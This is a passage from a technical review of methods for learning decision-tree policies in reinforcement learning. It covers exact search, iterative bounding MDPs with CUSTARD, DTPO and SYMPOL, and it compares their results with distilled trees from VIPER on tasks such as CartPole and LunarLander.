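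The comparison with exact copying is less fair, because most of the reduction in tree size comes from discarding irrelevant states. On a mutual exclusion protocol, which stops processes from using the same resource at once, Kinská and colleagues report that an ordinary dtControl tree has 171,373 nodes, 85,686 of them tests, while their own tree has no tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reduced dtControl's tree for the same protocol to 1,258 tests just by removing unreachable states and states with only one available action.

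Kinská and colleagues also found smaller trees than dtPaynt did on models where they expected dtPaynt's trees to be minimal. They suspect a hidden time limit or a bug. But dtPaynt's guarantee is about depth, so a tree with fewer nodes does not by itself contradict it. Their tool can also use more complicated tests taken from the model's description.

All these tools need a model small enough to solve. *1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit when a model comes in different sizes, for example with more or fewer processes. It fits a tree to optimal policies for a few small versions and applies it to a large one. The trees are usually close to optimal where this can be checked, but this is not guaranteed for the largest versions.

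### Searching with only a simulator

The method of Demirović and colleagues needs only a deterministic simulator, not a model. It searches the trees up to a given size by running them in the simulator. With $n$ tests in a fixed arrangement, $p$ possible choices for each test and $k$ possible actions at each leaf, there are $p^n k^{n+1}$ trees, so the method must avoid running most of them.

It does this by examining the states each run visited. Suppose the state is a single number, the tree has one test, and the possible thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. The search first runs the tree that tests whether the number is at least 1, and the smallest number that passes is 2.3. Since no state in this run fell between 1 and 2, a threshold of 2 would have given the same answer every time, and the agent would have taken the same actions and reached the same states. The search can therefore skip 2 and try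 3 next.

In a larger tree, the search keeps such a record for every test node. It holds the node's threshold fixed while it tries all combinations for the nodes that come later in the search order. During these runs, it records the smallest number that passes the node's test, and the next threshold must exceed this number. If no state passed the test, the search skips all higher thresholds for that feature. It also stops a run once the tree can no longer beat the best one so far. Because it tries smaller trees first, it returns the smallest of the best-performing trees.

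For CartPole trees of depth 2 and a single starting state, skipping reduced the number of runs from 2.2 million to 49,000. With 100 starting states, the search still tried only 88,000 trees. At depth 3, the average running time depended strongly on the number of thresholds per feature:

| Thresholds per feature | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 102 s | 6 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 1,420 s | 14 s | 31 s |
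| 15 | 10 s | 95 s | 113 s |
| 20 | 287 s | 446 s | 366 s |

In MountainCar, a car must build momentum to climb a hill, and in Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright. The times for CartPole are irregular because the search stops early if it finds a tree that balances the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps. A finer grid sometimes contains such a tree when a coarser one does not.

These times are practical for tasks with two to four features, but they grow exponentially with the number of tests. Skipping thresholds also requires a deterministic simulator. If chance affected the next state, one run would not reveal all the states a tree might visit, and a skipped threshold could matter in another run. The method only minimises or maximises the number of steps, which is a simpler objective than a general return. With several starting states, it optimises the worst case.

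Demirović and colleagues did not compare their trees with distilled ones because they considered the settings too different. Unlike distillation, their search can show that no tree within the set limits solves a task. For some starting states in Pendulum, it found that no such tree could reach the goal in 10,000 steps, and the researchers narrowed the range of starting states for their experiments. When a complete search fails, the user knows that the task needs a larger tree, a finer grid or different features. A distilled tree's failure is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the teacher, the training data or CART.

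## Building the tree as part of the decision problem

dtPaynt, SPOT and OMDT all need a solver that searches for trees. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* describes a direct method that leaves the search to standard reinforcement learning. Topin and colleagues change the task so that the agent has to ask about features before it can act well, and certain policies for the new task then correspond exactly to trees for the old one. A neural network can do the learning, but nobody has to fit a tree to the network afterwards, so the method has no imitation gap.

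### Asking before acting

The new task is called an iterative bounding MDP (IBMDP). Its state contains the true features of the original task, plus a lower and an upper bound on each feature, which record what the agent has found out so far. The agent can take any of the original actions or test whether a feature is at most some threshold. If it is, the threshold becomes the feature's upper bound; otherwise it becomes the lower bound. A test doesn't change the true features and earns a fixed reward $\zeta$, normally a small penalty. An original action earns its usual reward and advances the task by one step. It also resets all the bounds to their widest values, because a tree starts again at its root for every decision.

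The four-cell grid with its goal in the lower right gives a short example. Each coordinate runs from 0 to 2. The agent starts in the upper left cell and asks whether $x$ is at most 1. It then goes right after a yes and down after a no:

| Step | True position $(x, y)$ | Bounds on $x$ | Bounds on $y$ | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
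| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | go right | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down | 0 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down | 1 |

If the policy depends only on the bounds, a short procedure turns it into a tree:

1. Start with the widest bounds and look up what the policy does there.
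2. If it takes an original action, make a leaf with that action.
3. If it asks a question, make a test. Work out the bounds after a yes and after a no, look up the policy's choice for each, and return to step 2.

In the grid, this gives a tree with one test and two leaves. The tree behaves exactly like the policy in every state. If the policy keeps selecting tests, the procedure never ends, so in practice the method needs a limit on the number of tests.

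The user decides which questions are available. Topin and colleagues usually allow a few evenly spaced thresholds between a feature's current bounds. For CartPole, they treat the pole's angle as lying between −0.14 and 0.14 radians, so with three thresholds the first question about the angle can only use −0.07, 0 or 0.07. The answer narrows the bounds, so a second question can be more precise.

### Hiding the true state

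*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) lists three conditions a policy must meet to be a tree. It must depend only on the bounds, because a node applies the same test to every state that reaches it. It must ignore earlier bounds, because a tree keeps no record of past decisions. It must be deterministic, because each node has one fixed test or action.

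An agent that could see the true state would have no reason to gather information, so its policy would contain no tree. In the grid, it would go straight to the goal and earn an excellent 99.0 on average with $\gamma = 0.99$.

Hiding the true state causes a different problem. Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of whatever the agent observes next. Suppose the agent is in the lower left cell and knows that $x$ is at most 1. Moving right takes it to the goal and moving left takes it into a wall, but neither move is rewarded yet. The bounds reset after either move, so the agent observes the same thing. One-step Q-learning therefore assigns both moves the same value.

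One solution is to wait until the agent reaches its next leaf and use the value there, much as CQI does. But the algorithm would then have to simulate the questions leading to that leaf, which roughly doubles the computation. Topin and colleagues instead add a second Q-function, $Q_o$, which sees the true state during training. They call it omniscient. After each step they move both Q-functions towards

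$$r + \gamma\, Q_o\big(s', o', \arg\max_{a} Q(o', a)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new true state and $o'$ the new bounds. The ordinary function $Q$ chooses the next action from the bounds alone, and $Q_o$ estimates what that action is worth in the state the agent is really in. In the lower left cell, going right now gets the higher value because $Q_o$ can tell that it leads to the goal. After training, only $Q$ is needed to extract the tree.

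The method, called CUSTARD, works with several learning algorithms. It was tested with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, and with MFEC, which estimates Q-values from similar past experiences. It was also tested with PPO, which trains one network to choose actions and a second, the critic, to estimate values. The acting network receives only the bounds, while the critic receives the full state.

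### Results against VIPER

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* compares CUSTARD with VIPER on three tasks, with 50 runs per method. VIPER copied either a DQN network or an exact optimal policy. All CartPole trees had a depth limit of 2, and a perfect score was 200:

| Method | CartPole return | PrereqWorld depth | PotholeWorld return | PotholeWorld depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, network as teacher | 200.00 | 5.70 | 46.30 | 6.00 |
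| VIPER, exact teacher | 200.00 | 6.00 | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 198.72 | 4.28 | 46.92 | 5.36 |
| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.32 | 4.16 | 45.39 | 1.04 |
| CUSTARD with MFEC | 200.00 | 3.92 | 49.18 | 9.74 |

In PrereqWorld, the agent builds a goal item out of parts, some of which need parts of their own. All methods scored close to the maximum of −4 in the seven-item version, so the comparison is about tree size. The goal needs items A and B, A needs C, and B needs D. A tree of depth 3 is enough. It first tests whether the agent has A. If not, it tests for C, then makes A if the agent has C and makes C otherwise. If the agent has A, the tree tests for B, and if B is missing, it tests for D.

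CUSTARD with MFEC came close to this. The average and standard deviation of its tree depths are consistent with 46 trees of depth 4 and four of depth 3. VIPER's trees had a depth of 6 in every run with the exact teacher. The difference in size grew in versions with more items.

However, the exact teacher makes VIPER's task harder than necessary. The agent can begin with the parts for A or those for B, so many states have several optimal actions, and Topin and colleagues broke these ties at random. The teacher may therefore start with A's parts in one state and B's in another, with no pattern that a few tests could capture. VIPER might have produced a smaller tree from a teacher that used a consistent order.

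PotholeWorld tests the imitation gap more directly. The agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road and observes only its position. Lane 1 gives 10% less reward than the others but has no potholes, while each pothole in lanes 2 and 3 subtracts 5 points. A tree that always stays in lane 1 needs no tests and scores about 45, so CUSTARD with PPO learned almost nothing beyond that. CUSTARD with MFEC came close to the maximum of 50 and clearly beat VIPER, but its tree was deep.

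CUSTARD earned more reward than VIPER at every depth limit the researchers tried. When a tree is too shallow to avoid the potholes, CUSTARD uses lane 1, whereas VIPER still tries to copy the teacher's lane changes. Topin and colleagues designed the road so that pruning the best deep tree would not give the best shallow one. The result confirms that direct learning can avoid an imitation gap, but it cannot show how common this advantage is, because the task was built to have such a gap.

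### A search for memoryless policies

Kohler and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that sees only the bounds faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent has incomplete information about the state. The best policy for a POMDP generally uses the history of observations to work out where the agent is likely to be. A tree cannot use this history, so learning one in an IBMDP means finding the best deterministic memoryless policy, one that always makes the same choice for the same current observation.

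Littman showed in 1994 that this problem is NP-hard even with full knowledge of the transitions and rewards. The number of policies grows very fast. In the four-cell grid, with one possible question about each coordinate, there are nine combinations of bounds, with six choices for each (four moves and two questions). That makes $6^9$, or about 10 million, memoryless policies, although many of them give the same tree.

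The values of a few policies on this grid show other difficulties. Kohler and colleagues use one discount factor for moves and questions, so each question takes up a full time step. Once the one-test tree has reached the goal, it alternates between asking, which earns $\zeta$, and moving, which earns 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, its value there is

$$V_{\text{goal}} = \zeta + \gamma + \gamma^2\zeta + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\zeta + \gamma}{1 - \gamma^2} = \frac{1.49}{0.0199} \approx 74.9$$

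From a cell next to the goal, the agent first asks a question and makes a move that earns nothing, so the value is $\zeta + \gamma^2 V_{\text{goal}} \approx 73.9$. From the upper left cell it has to do this twice, for a value of about 72.9. The same kind of calculation gives the values of other policies:

| Policy | From the goal | From upper right | From lower left | From upper left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
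| One test | 74.9 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| A second test in the left column | 74.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| Asking forever | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always going down | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 49.75 |

The one-test tree has the best average of any deterministic memoryless policy, but always going down is far better from the goal and the cell above it. In an ordinary MDP, some policy is best from every state, and Q-learning relies on this. Here, a change that raises the value of one situation can lower the value of another. An agent that stays at the goal will keep getting evidence against asking questions, since moving at once earns 1 and asking earns only 0.5.

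A random policy that chooses right or down with equal probability is also better than the tree. It always reaches the goal eventually, never tests a feature, and earns about 98. Algorithms that adjust action probabilities may therefore move towards a policy that isn't a tree.

The one-test tree earns the most in this grid only if the reward for asking is positive. With $\zeta = 0$, it would earn only 48.8, less than always going down, because the agent cannot tell that it has reached the goal. It has to ask again before every move, so it collects a reward only every second step. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoids this by giving questions a separate discount factor, which can be 1. With that change and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the one-test tree would earn 98.0, while always going down would still earn 49.75. The one-test tree's advantage would be much larger, so the experiments on this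 grid test a less favourable version of the method than the original.

### What the learning algorithms found

Kohler and colleagues ran six algorithms on the grid: Q-learning, the closely related Sarsa, a policy gradient method, and an asymmetric version of each. Like CUSTARD, the asymmetric versions use the true state during training but not in the final policy. The researchers tried 100 values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, with 100 runs for each.

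None of the algorithms found the one-test tree reliably, and they most often returned a tree with no tests. At $\zeta = 0.5$, Q-learning did so in almost every run, even though a tree with no tests earns about a third less than the best tree. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the best tree more often than the ordinary versions did. When $\zeta$ was so low or so high that the best policy was to act without asking or to ask forever, the algorithms usually found that policy.

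A second experiment compared three versions of the same task across many training settings. In the grid without questions, Q-learning found an optimal policy in about 50% of runs. It did equally well in the IBMDP when the agent could see the true state. When the agent saw only the bounds, the rate fell to about 3%. This drop occurred only when the true state was hidden, so the extra actions and the bounds do not explain it.

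The 3% is an average over all the settings, including many bad ones, so it does not measure how well a carefully tuned algorithm can do. The bad settings also explain why Q-learning solves a four-cell grid only half the time. With their best settings at $\zeta = 0.5$, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa both found the best tree in ten out of ten runs, according to a table in the paper's supplement. So the type of algorithm that Topin and colleagues used can solve the task. But finding those settings for a four-cell grid took a search over 768 combinations, with up to a million steps per run.

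### The CartPole reproduction

Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the CartPole results, with trees of depth at most 2 and 20 runs for each setting. The scores are out of 200:

| Learner | Average with the best setting | Most frequent tree | Best tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTARD with PPO | 139 | 12 | 175 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 53 | 9.5 | 160 |

The most common trees were trivial and either pushed the cart the same way at every step or kept repeating the same test. A typical tree from imitation scored about 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200. Imitation was also more consistent, producing trees with almost the same structure in every run, whereas the direct trees ranged from very good to useless.

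These scores are far below the averages of 198.72 and 199.32 that Topin and colleagues reported. The depth limit may be part of the reason. Topin and colleagues say that an agent can be barred from asking after a certain number of steps, but not how the learning algorithms enforced this. Kohler and colleagues tried either ending the episode or penalizing the agent when it asked too often, and they also tried setting no limit. They did not try removing the questions from the available actions, the closest reading of the original description, because their definition of an MDP has the same actions in every state.

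The depth limit causes a further problem with some numbers of thresholds. With three thresholds per feature, as in the original CartPole runs of DQN and PPO, an agent can narrow a feature to a quarter of its range with one question at the quarter mark or with two questions that each halve the range. Both routes give the same bounds at different depths, so a policy that observes only the bounds cannot always determine whether another question is allowed. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) proves that this ambiguity disappears when the number of thresholds plus one is prime, for example with one or two thresholds.

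The reproduction also trained DQN for only a million steps, which may be fewer than 10,000 full-length episodes, while the original trained it for a million episodes. DQN had trouble in the reproduction even with ordinary CartPole, where the full state is observable, so its average of 53 is weak evidence about trees. PPO is a better test, because its training budget was similar to the original's and it solved ordinary CartPole within a few thousand steps. Kohler and colleagues did not test CUSTARD with MFEC, the version that had done best.

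The comparison with imitation also depends on more than the objectives, because VIPER's CART trees can use any threshold, while the direct agents had only two or three per question. This direct method was unreliable with the settings the researchers tried. Depth-2 trees can copy a CartPole teacher well, so direct learning can improve on imitation only slightly in CartPole.

### Why classification is different

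Hiding the true state does no harm in classification tasks. Any classification problem can be written as an MDP in which the agent sees one training example at each step and chooses a label. It earns 1 if the label is correct, and the next example is random regardless of the label chosen. Kohler and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for these MDPs, the bounds contain all the information that matters.

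The agent cannot influence which examples it sees, so all examples that fit the current bounds are equally likely, whatever policy it follows. The bounds can therefore serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. The reward for choosing a label is the share of matching examples with that label, and the chance that a test returns yes is the share of matching examples that pass it.

Marton's example of 20 Titanic passengers, 7 of whom survived, illustrates this. With the widest bounds, predicting "died" for everyone earns $13/20 = 0.65$ on average. Asking whether the passenger is younger than 18.5 leads to the younger group with probability 0.2 and the older group with probability 0.8. The best label in each group is right for 3 of the 4 younger passengers and 12 of the 16 older ones, so the expected reward rises to 0.75. Without discounting, the question is worth asking if the penalty for asking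 it is less than 0.10.

The four-cell grid has no such fixed shares. If the agent knows that $x$ is greater than 1, it is in the upper right cell or in the goal. An agent whose policy is to go down there will almost always be in the goal, while one that goes up will often be stuck in the upper right cell. The meaning of the observation therefore changes as the agent learns and updates its policy.

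Kohler and colleagues confirmed the difference in 2026 with a classification task of four examples. Standard algorithms consistently found the best one-test tree without access to the true state. They conclude that partial observability is the main obstacle to learning trees this way.

Their earlier work shows that it isn't the only one. In 2023 they tested CUSTARD on classification tasks with 16 examples and two features, where a tree of depth 2 classifies every example correctly. Neither the DQN nor the PPO version found this tree consistently. Kohler and colleagues then built a version that calculates all values exactly and stores the policy in a table, and it always succeeded. When they replaced either the table or the exact values with a neural network, the method became unreliable again. Q-learning and Sarsa also failed, even after the researchers rewrote the tasks as ordinary MDPs.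 Policy iteration, which uses the full model, solved them. Removing the partial observability makes the best tree reachable, but a learning algorithm can still miss it, even with only 16 examples.

On real datasets, an exact calculation does much better than reinforcement learning. In *Breiman meets Bellman*, Kohler and colleagues describe DPDT, which treats a set of training examples and the current depth as the state. The agent either splits the set with a test or stops and assigns a label. DPDT considers only a few promising tests for each set, namely those CART uses when run on that set. It then works backwards from the smallest sets to find the best combination of tests. The resulting tree is never worse than CART's own on the training data. It can be better because a test that CART would use only lower down can become the root, which solves the "both high or both low" pattern.

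The table gives the share of training examples that trees of depth 3 classify correctly on four of the 16 datasets:

| Dataset | CUSTARD | CART | DPDT | Optimal tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.715 | 0.968 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Bean | 0.182 | 0.777 | 0.853 | 0.871 |
| Segment | 0.137 | 0.574 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| Bank | 0.496 | 0.933 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

CUSTARD did worse than CART on all 16 datasets, even though partial observability should not matter in these tasks. DPDT came close to the optimal solver with much less computation. On Bean, it evaluated about 26,000 candidate tests, compared with about 5 million for the solver.

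DPDT doesn't learn policies for tasks in which actions affect later states, and Kohler and colleagues say that finding a method with a similar guarantee for such tasks is an open problem. DPDT could still improve distillation, because each round of DAgger or VIPER is a classification problem. It could replace CART in those rounds and reduce the losses from greedy fitting, though not the imitation gap.

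### How far the advice reaches

Kohler and colleagues (2026) conclude that trying to overcome partial observability "seems like a bad research direction". They recommend imitation, or trees whose shape the user fixes in advance and whose tests the algorithm adjusts. They add that IBMDPs also require somebody to choose the available questions, and that nobody knows in advance which value of $\zeta$ will give a tree of the desired size.

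The advice is sensible for someone who needs a working tree for a task like CartPole, where imitation gave better trees with less tuning. The evidence is weaker for tasks where a small tree has to behave differently from the best unrestricted policy, such as PotholeWorld, which the 2026 experiments do not include. On the four-cell grid, imitation also missed the best tree in many runs when the teacher broke ties unhelpfully.

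The advice also doesn't favor distillation over direct learning in general, since trees of fixed shape are learned directly too. The result applies to methods that show the learner only bounds on the true state and train it to choose which questions to ask. It is not evidence against Vos and Verwer's OMDT, SPOT, dtPaynt or the search by Demirović and colleagues, which all work differently.

How hard it is to find an optimal tree for the four-cell grid depends heavily on the formulation. With two possible tests and four actions for each leaf, there are only $2 \times 4^2 = 32$ trees with one test. Running each tree from all four starting cells takes 128 short episodes and is certain to find an optimal one. Q-learning in the IBMDP usually failed to find an optimal tree after a million steps.

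## Trees trained by policy gradient, compared with distilled trees

Many neural network policies are trained by policy gradient, using only a simulator. The agent runs its current policy, then makes the actions that turned out well more probable. Policy Tree applied this method to trees in 2015, but its splits were permanent and every leaf held a weighted formula. DTPO and SYMPOL, both from 2024, use policy gradient to train whole trees with a fixed output at each leaf. Distillation from a neural network also needs only a simulator, so the two methods can be compared on the same benchmark tasks.

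Both methods are based on PPO and use the advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is positive if the action is better than what the policy usually does in that state. The critic network helps estimate the advantage, but only during training.

### How DTPO refits its tree

DTPO, the 2024 method by Vos and Verwer, never calculates how the return would change if a threshold moved. It works out what the tree's action probabilities should have been and fits a new tree to them:

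1. Start with a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken.
3. For every visited state, adjust the tree's action probabilities by one step along the policy gradient.
4. Fit a regression tree to the adjusted probabilities, using a greedy algorithm like CART and a limit on the number of leaves.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the estimated objective, update the critic, and return to step 2.

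If the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, step 3 replaces the log-probability of each action $k$ with

$$\log \pi(k \mid s_t) + \eta\, \hat{A}_t \left(\mathbb{1}[k = a_t] - \pi(k \mid s_t)\right)$$

and rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[k = a_t]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others.

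Suppose the tree is still a single leaf that pushes the CartPole cart left or right with equal probability, and $\eta = 1$. In one state, the pole leans left and the agent pushes left with an advantage of 1, so the target probability of pushing left rises from 0.5 to 0.73. In another state, the pole leans right and the agent pushes left with an advantage of −1, so the target falls to 0.27. A single leaf would average the two targets and stay at 0.5. The regression tree separates them by splitting on which way the pole leans.

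Every 10 rounds, DTPO also tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action at each leaf. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best of these versions.

DTPO grows a new tree in every round, so it can replace a bad root test, which Policy Tree and CQI cannot do. But it fits the new tree only to the latest batch, so it can lose previously learned behavior in states that the batch doesn't contain. It therefore needs large batches, and Vos and Verwer suggest batches of 50,000 steps for harder tasks.

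In DTPO, the user sets only the maximum number of leaves, and the fitting algorithm determines where the tree grows. SYMPOL starts from a full tree of fixed depth. Kohler and colleagues were therefore wrong about DTPO when they wrote in 2026 that both methods fix the depth and arrangement of the nodes in advance and learn only the labels, though the description suits SYMPOL better.

### DTPO and VIPER on 17 tasks

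Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with three random seeds per task and at most 16 leaves per tree. Thirteen of the tasks came from their earlier work on OMDT, but here no method received the full model. VIPER's teacher was a DQN.

VIPER had the higher average return on 10 tasks and DTPO on seven. If a difference counts as clear only when it exceeds twice its standard error, DTPO won four tasks, VIPER won two, and 11 were undecided. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the error. These are the six clear cases:

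| Task | DQN teacher | VIPER | DTPO | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation3D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 | 53.20 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| System administrator, tree network | 4,840 | 4,843 | 5,412 | 5,506 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −154 | −207 | −628 | −149 |
| FrozenLake, 12 by 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In the first three tasks, VIPER did as well as its DQN teacher, which performed badly. VIPER could instead have copied a PPO network, which learned all three tasks well. DTPO therefore won these tasks because DQN was the wrong teacher, not because copying loses return. Tic-tac-toe is the only clear win for DTPO in which VIPER had a good teacher and lost much of the teacher's return.

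DTPO lost on FrozenLake and Pendulum for different reasons. On FrozenLake, the agent earns a reward only at the goal, which the PPO network hardly ever learned to reach either. On Pendulum, both networks did well and VIPER found a 16-leaf tree that scores −207, so DTPO probably got stuck in a local optimum.

The imitation gap can also shrink quickly as trees grow. In the OMDT experiments, VIPER's depth-3 trees, which had at most eight leaves, did badly on FrozenLake 12 by 12 and xor. With up to 16 leaves, VIPER came within 0.02 of its teacher on the same FrozenLake task and scored 997 out of 1,000 on xor.

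In a second experiment, Vos and Verwer varied the number of leaves and reported the best of six runs. VIPER did better on Pendulum with 8 or 16 leaves. DTPO did better with 16 or more leaves on CartPoleSwingup, a harder version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down. In the main experiment, however, VIPER had the higher average on CartPoleSwingup with 16 leaves, 444 against 414. Reporting the best run favours a method whose results vary more between runs, as DTPO's did here.

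### How a soft tree loses return when its tests become hard

An older way to train a tree by gradient is to make its tests soft. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early example. A soft test sends each state down both branches, with a share $\sigma(\alpha(x - t))$ going to the "yes" side, where $x$ is the feature, $t$ is the threshold, $\alpha$ is the test's sharpness, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The tree's output is the average of all its leaves, weighted by the share of the state that reaches each one. This average changes smoothly with the thresholds, so gradient descent works. Because a soft tree has no single path to follow, the user makes the tests hard after training.

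The corridor with a gap shows what can go wrong. The best policy there is to walk, jump and walk, for a return of 7.2. Suppose a soft tree with $\alpha = 4$ first tests whether the cell number is above 2.1. The "no" branch leads to leaf A, which jumps with probability 0.3. The "yes" branch leads to a second test, whether the cell number is above 2.6. From there, "no" leads to leaf B, which always jumps, and "yes" leads to leaf C, which always walks. The agent takes the more probable action:

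| Cell | Share at A | Share at B | Share at C | Probability of jumping | Soft tree | Hard tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.31 | walk | walk |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.55 | jump | walk |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.17 | walk | walk |

The soft tree is optimal, but making its tests hard sends cell 2 entirely to leaf A, so the robot walks into the gap and the return falls to 0. Moving the first threshold from 2.1 to 1.9 would make the hard tree optimal too, so the size limit does not cause the failure. Training did not move the threshold because the soft tree already chose the right actions.

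Soft tests also often combine several features. The root test of one CartPole tree weights the cart's position by −1.14, the pole's angle by 0.94, and two other features by smaller amounts. A hard single-feature test can use only one of the four.

*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) measured how much return is lost when π-PRL, which trains a soft mixture of short if-else programs, extracts one hard program from the mixture. On a task where a running robot must clear hurdles, the return fell from 250 to −849, and further training raised it only to −444. The mixture had settled almost completely on one program before extraction, so discarding the others explains little of the loss. Most of it probably came from replacing the chosen program's soft tests with hard ones.

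### SYMPOL: hard tests with approximate gradients

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by keeping the tests hard throughout training. The method, SYMPOL, starts with a full tree of depth 7, which has 127 tests. Every node stores a score and a threshold for each feature.

When the agent acts, each node uses only the feature with the highest score. The node applies $\sigma$ to the difference between the feature's value and its threshold, then rounds the result to 0 or 1. The agent therefore follows a single path, as in an ordinary tree.

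When SYMPOL computes gradients, it ignores the rounding. Suppose the pole's angle is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.02. The unrounded value is $\sigma(0.03) \approx 0.507$, which rounds to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.021 lowers the unrounded value by about 0.00025 but doesn't change the rounded one. SYMPOL uses the slope of the unrounded value in place of the true derivative, which is zero. It treats the choice of feature the same way. Because the agent uses the rounded values, a step based on these slopes may not improve the tree.

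A small update near the root can also redirect many states at once. SYMPOL has four measures to keep training stable. Marton and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the normalised scores over five control tasks:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.988 |
| Without weight decay, which keeps feature scores and leaf values small enough to change later | 0.865 |
| Without collecting more steps per update as training goes on | 0.598 |
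| Without increasing the batch size in the same way | 0.372 |
| With the same architecture for the critic as for the policy | 0.080 |

By the end of training, SYMPOL collects 128 times as many steps between updates as at the start. Like DTPO, it needs a lot of data per update because trees change abruptly. The last row also shows how much this direct method depends on a neural network, even though the final policy doesn't use one.

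After training, SYMPOL removes tests whose answer is already certain. For example, if a branch is reached only when $x$ is at most 0.5, it doesn't need to test whether $x$ is at most 0.6. The pruned trees have about 25 tests on average on the control tasks.

### Return before and after conversion

Marton and colleagues trained each method five times for a million steps and tested each result in five episodes. They compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from a PPO network and with soft trees that they made hard after training. The table gives the return of the trained policy, followed by the return of the final readable tree:

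| Task | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Soft tree made hard | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | −71 → −97 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 | −79 → −80 |
| LunarLander | 256 → −197 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 | −9 → −57 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 | 87 → 94 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −169 → −1,251 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 | −305 → −323 |

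In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part pendulum by driving only the middle joint. On LunarLander, SYMPOL scores −9 in validation episodes and −57 in separate test episodes. Its tree does not change after training, so the drop is not a conversion loss.

Marton and colleagues emphasise that SYMPOL has no conversion loss, but the final return matters more to a user. On Acrobot, the depth-8 distilled tree lost 4 points in conversion and still scored slightly higher than SYMPOL. On LunarLander, SYMPOL has the best tree in the table, but its score of −57 is far below the network's test score of 241.

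Another five tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. SYMPOL did clearly better than the best distilled tree on two of them. In one, the agent starts at a random place in an empty room, and SYMPOL scored 0.964 against 0.845. In the other, LavaGap 7, the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, and SYMPOL scored 0.953 against 0.801. The distilled tree still beat its teacher network on LavaGap 7, which scored 0.760.

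### How strong the distilled trees were

In the main text of their paper, Marton and colleagues call their distilled trees a version of DAgger. According to the appendix, they fitted each tree once, to 25 recorded episodes of the teacher, which is behavioral cloning without DAgger's later rounds. They also ran VIPER on the tasks with discrete actions, and it did little better than these trees. Its depth-8 trees scored 480 on CartPole and −169 on LunarLander.

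These VIPER scores differ greatly from those in other papers:

| Task | Vos and Verwer, 16 leaves | Marton and colleagues, depth 8 | Hu and colleagues, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −87 | −75 | −68 |
| LunarLander | not tested | −169 | 164 |
| DoorKey | not tested | 0.963 | 0.55 |

In DoorKey, another MiniGrid task, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The teacher networks used by Marton and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues were about equally good on CartPole and DoorKey, and both scored well above 200 on LunarLander. The differences between their VIPER results on LunarLander and DoorKey must therefore come mostly from how they ran VIPER or from which versions of the tasks they used. On LunarLander, two VIPER implementations differ by 333 points, which is more than SYMPOL's lead over either distilled tree in the previous table.

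*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* gives further reason to doubt SYMPOL's win on LunarLander. On a version with continuous engine power, a distilled tree pruned to 32 leaves still averaged 206. SYMPOL's trees, with about 28 leaves, scored −57 on the version with discrete engine commands. Although the two versions differ, the gap suggests that distillation can do much better than Marton and colleagues' results imply.

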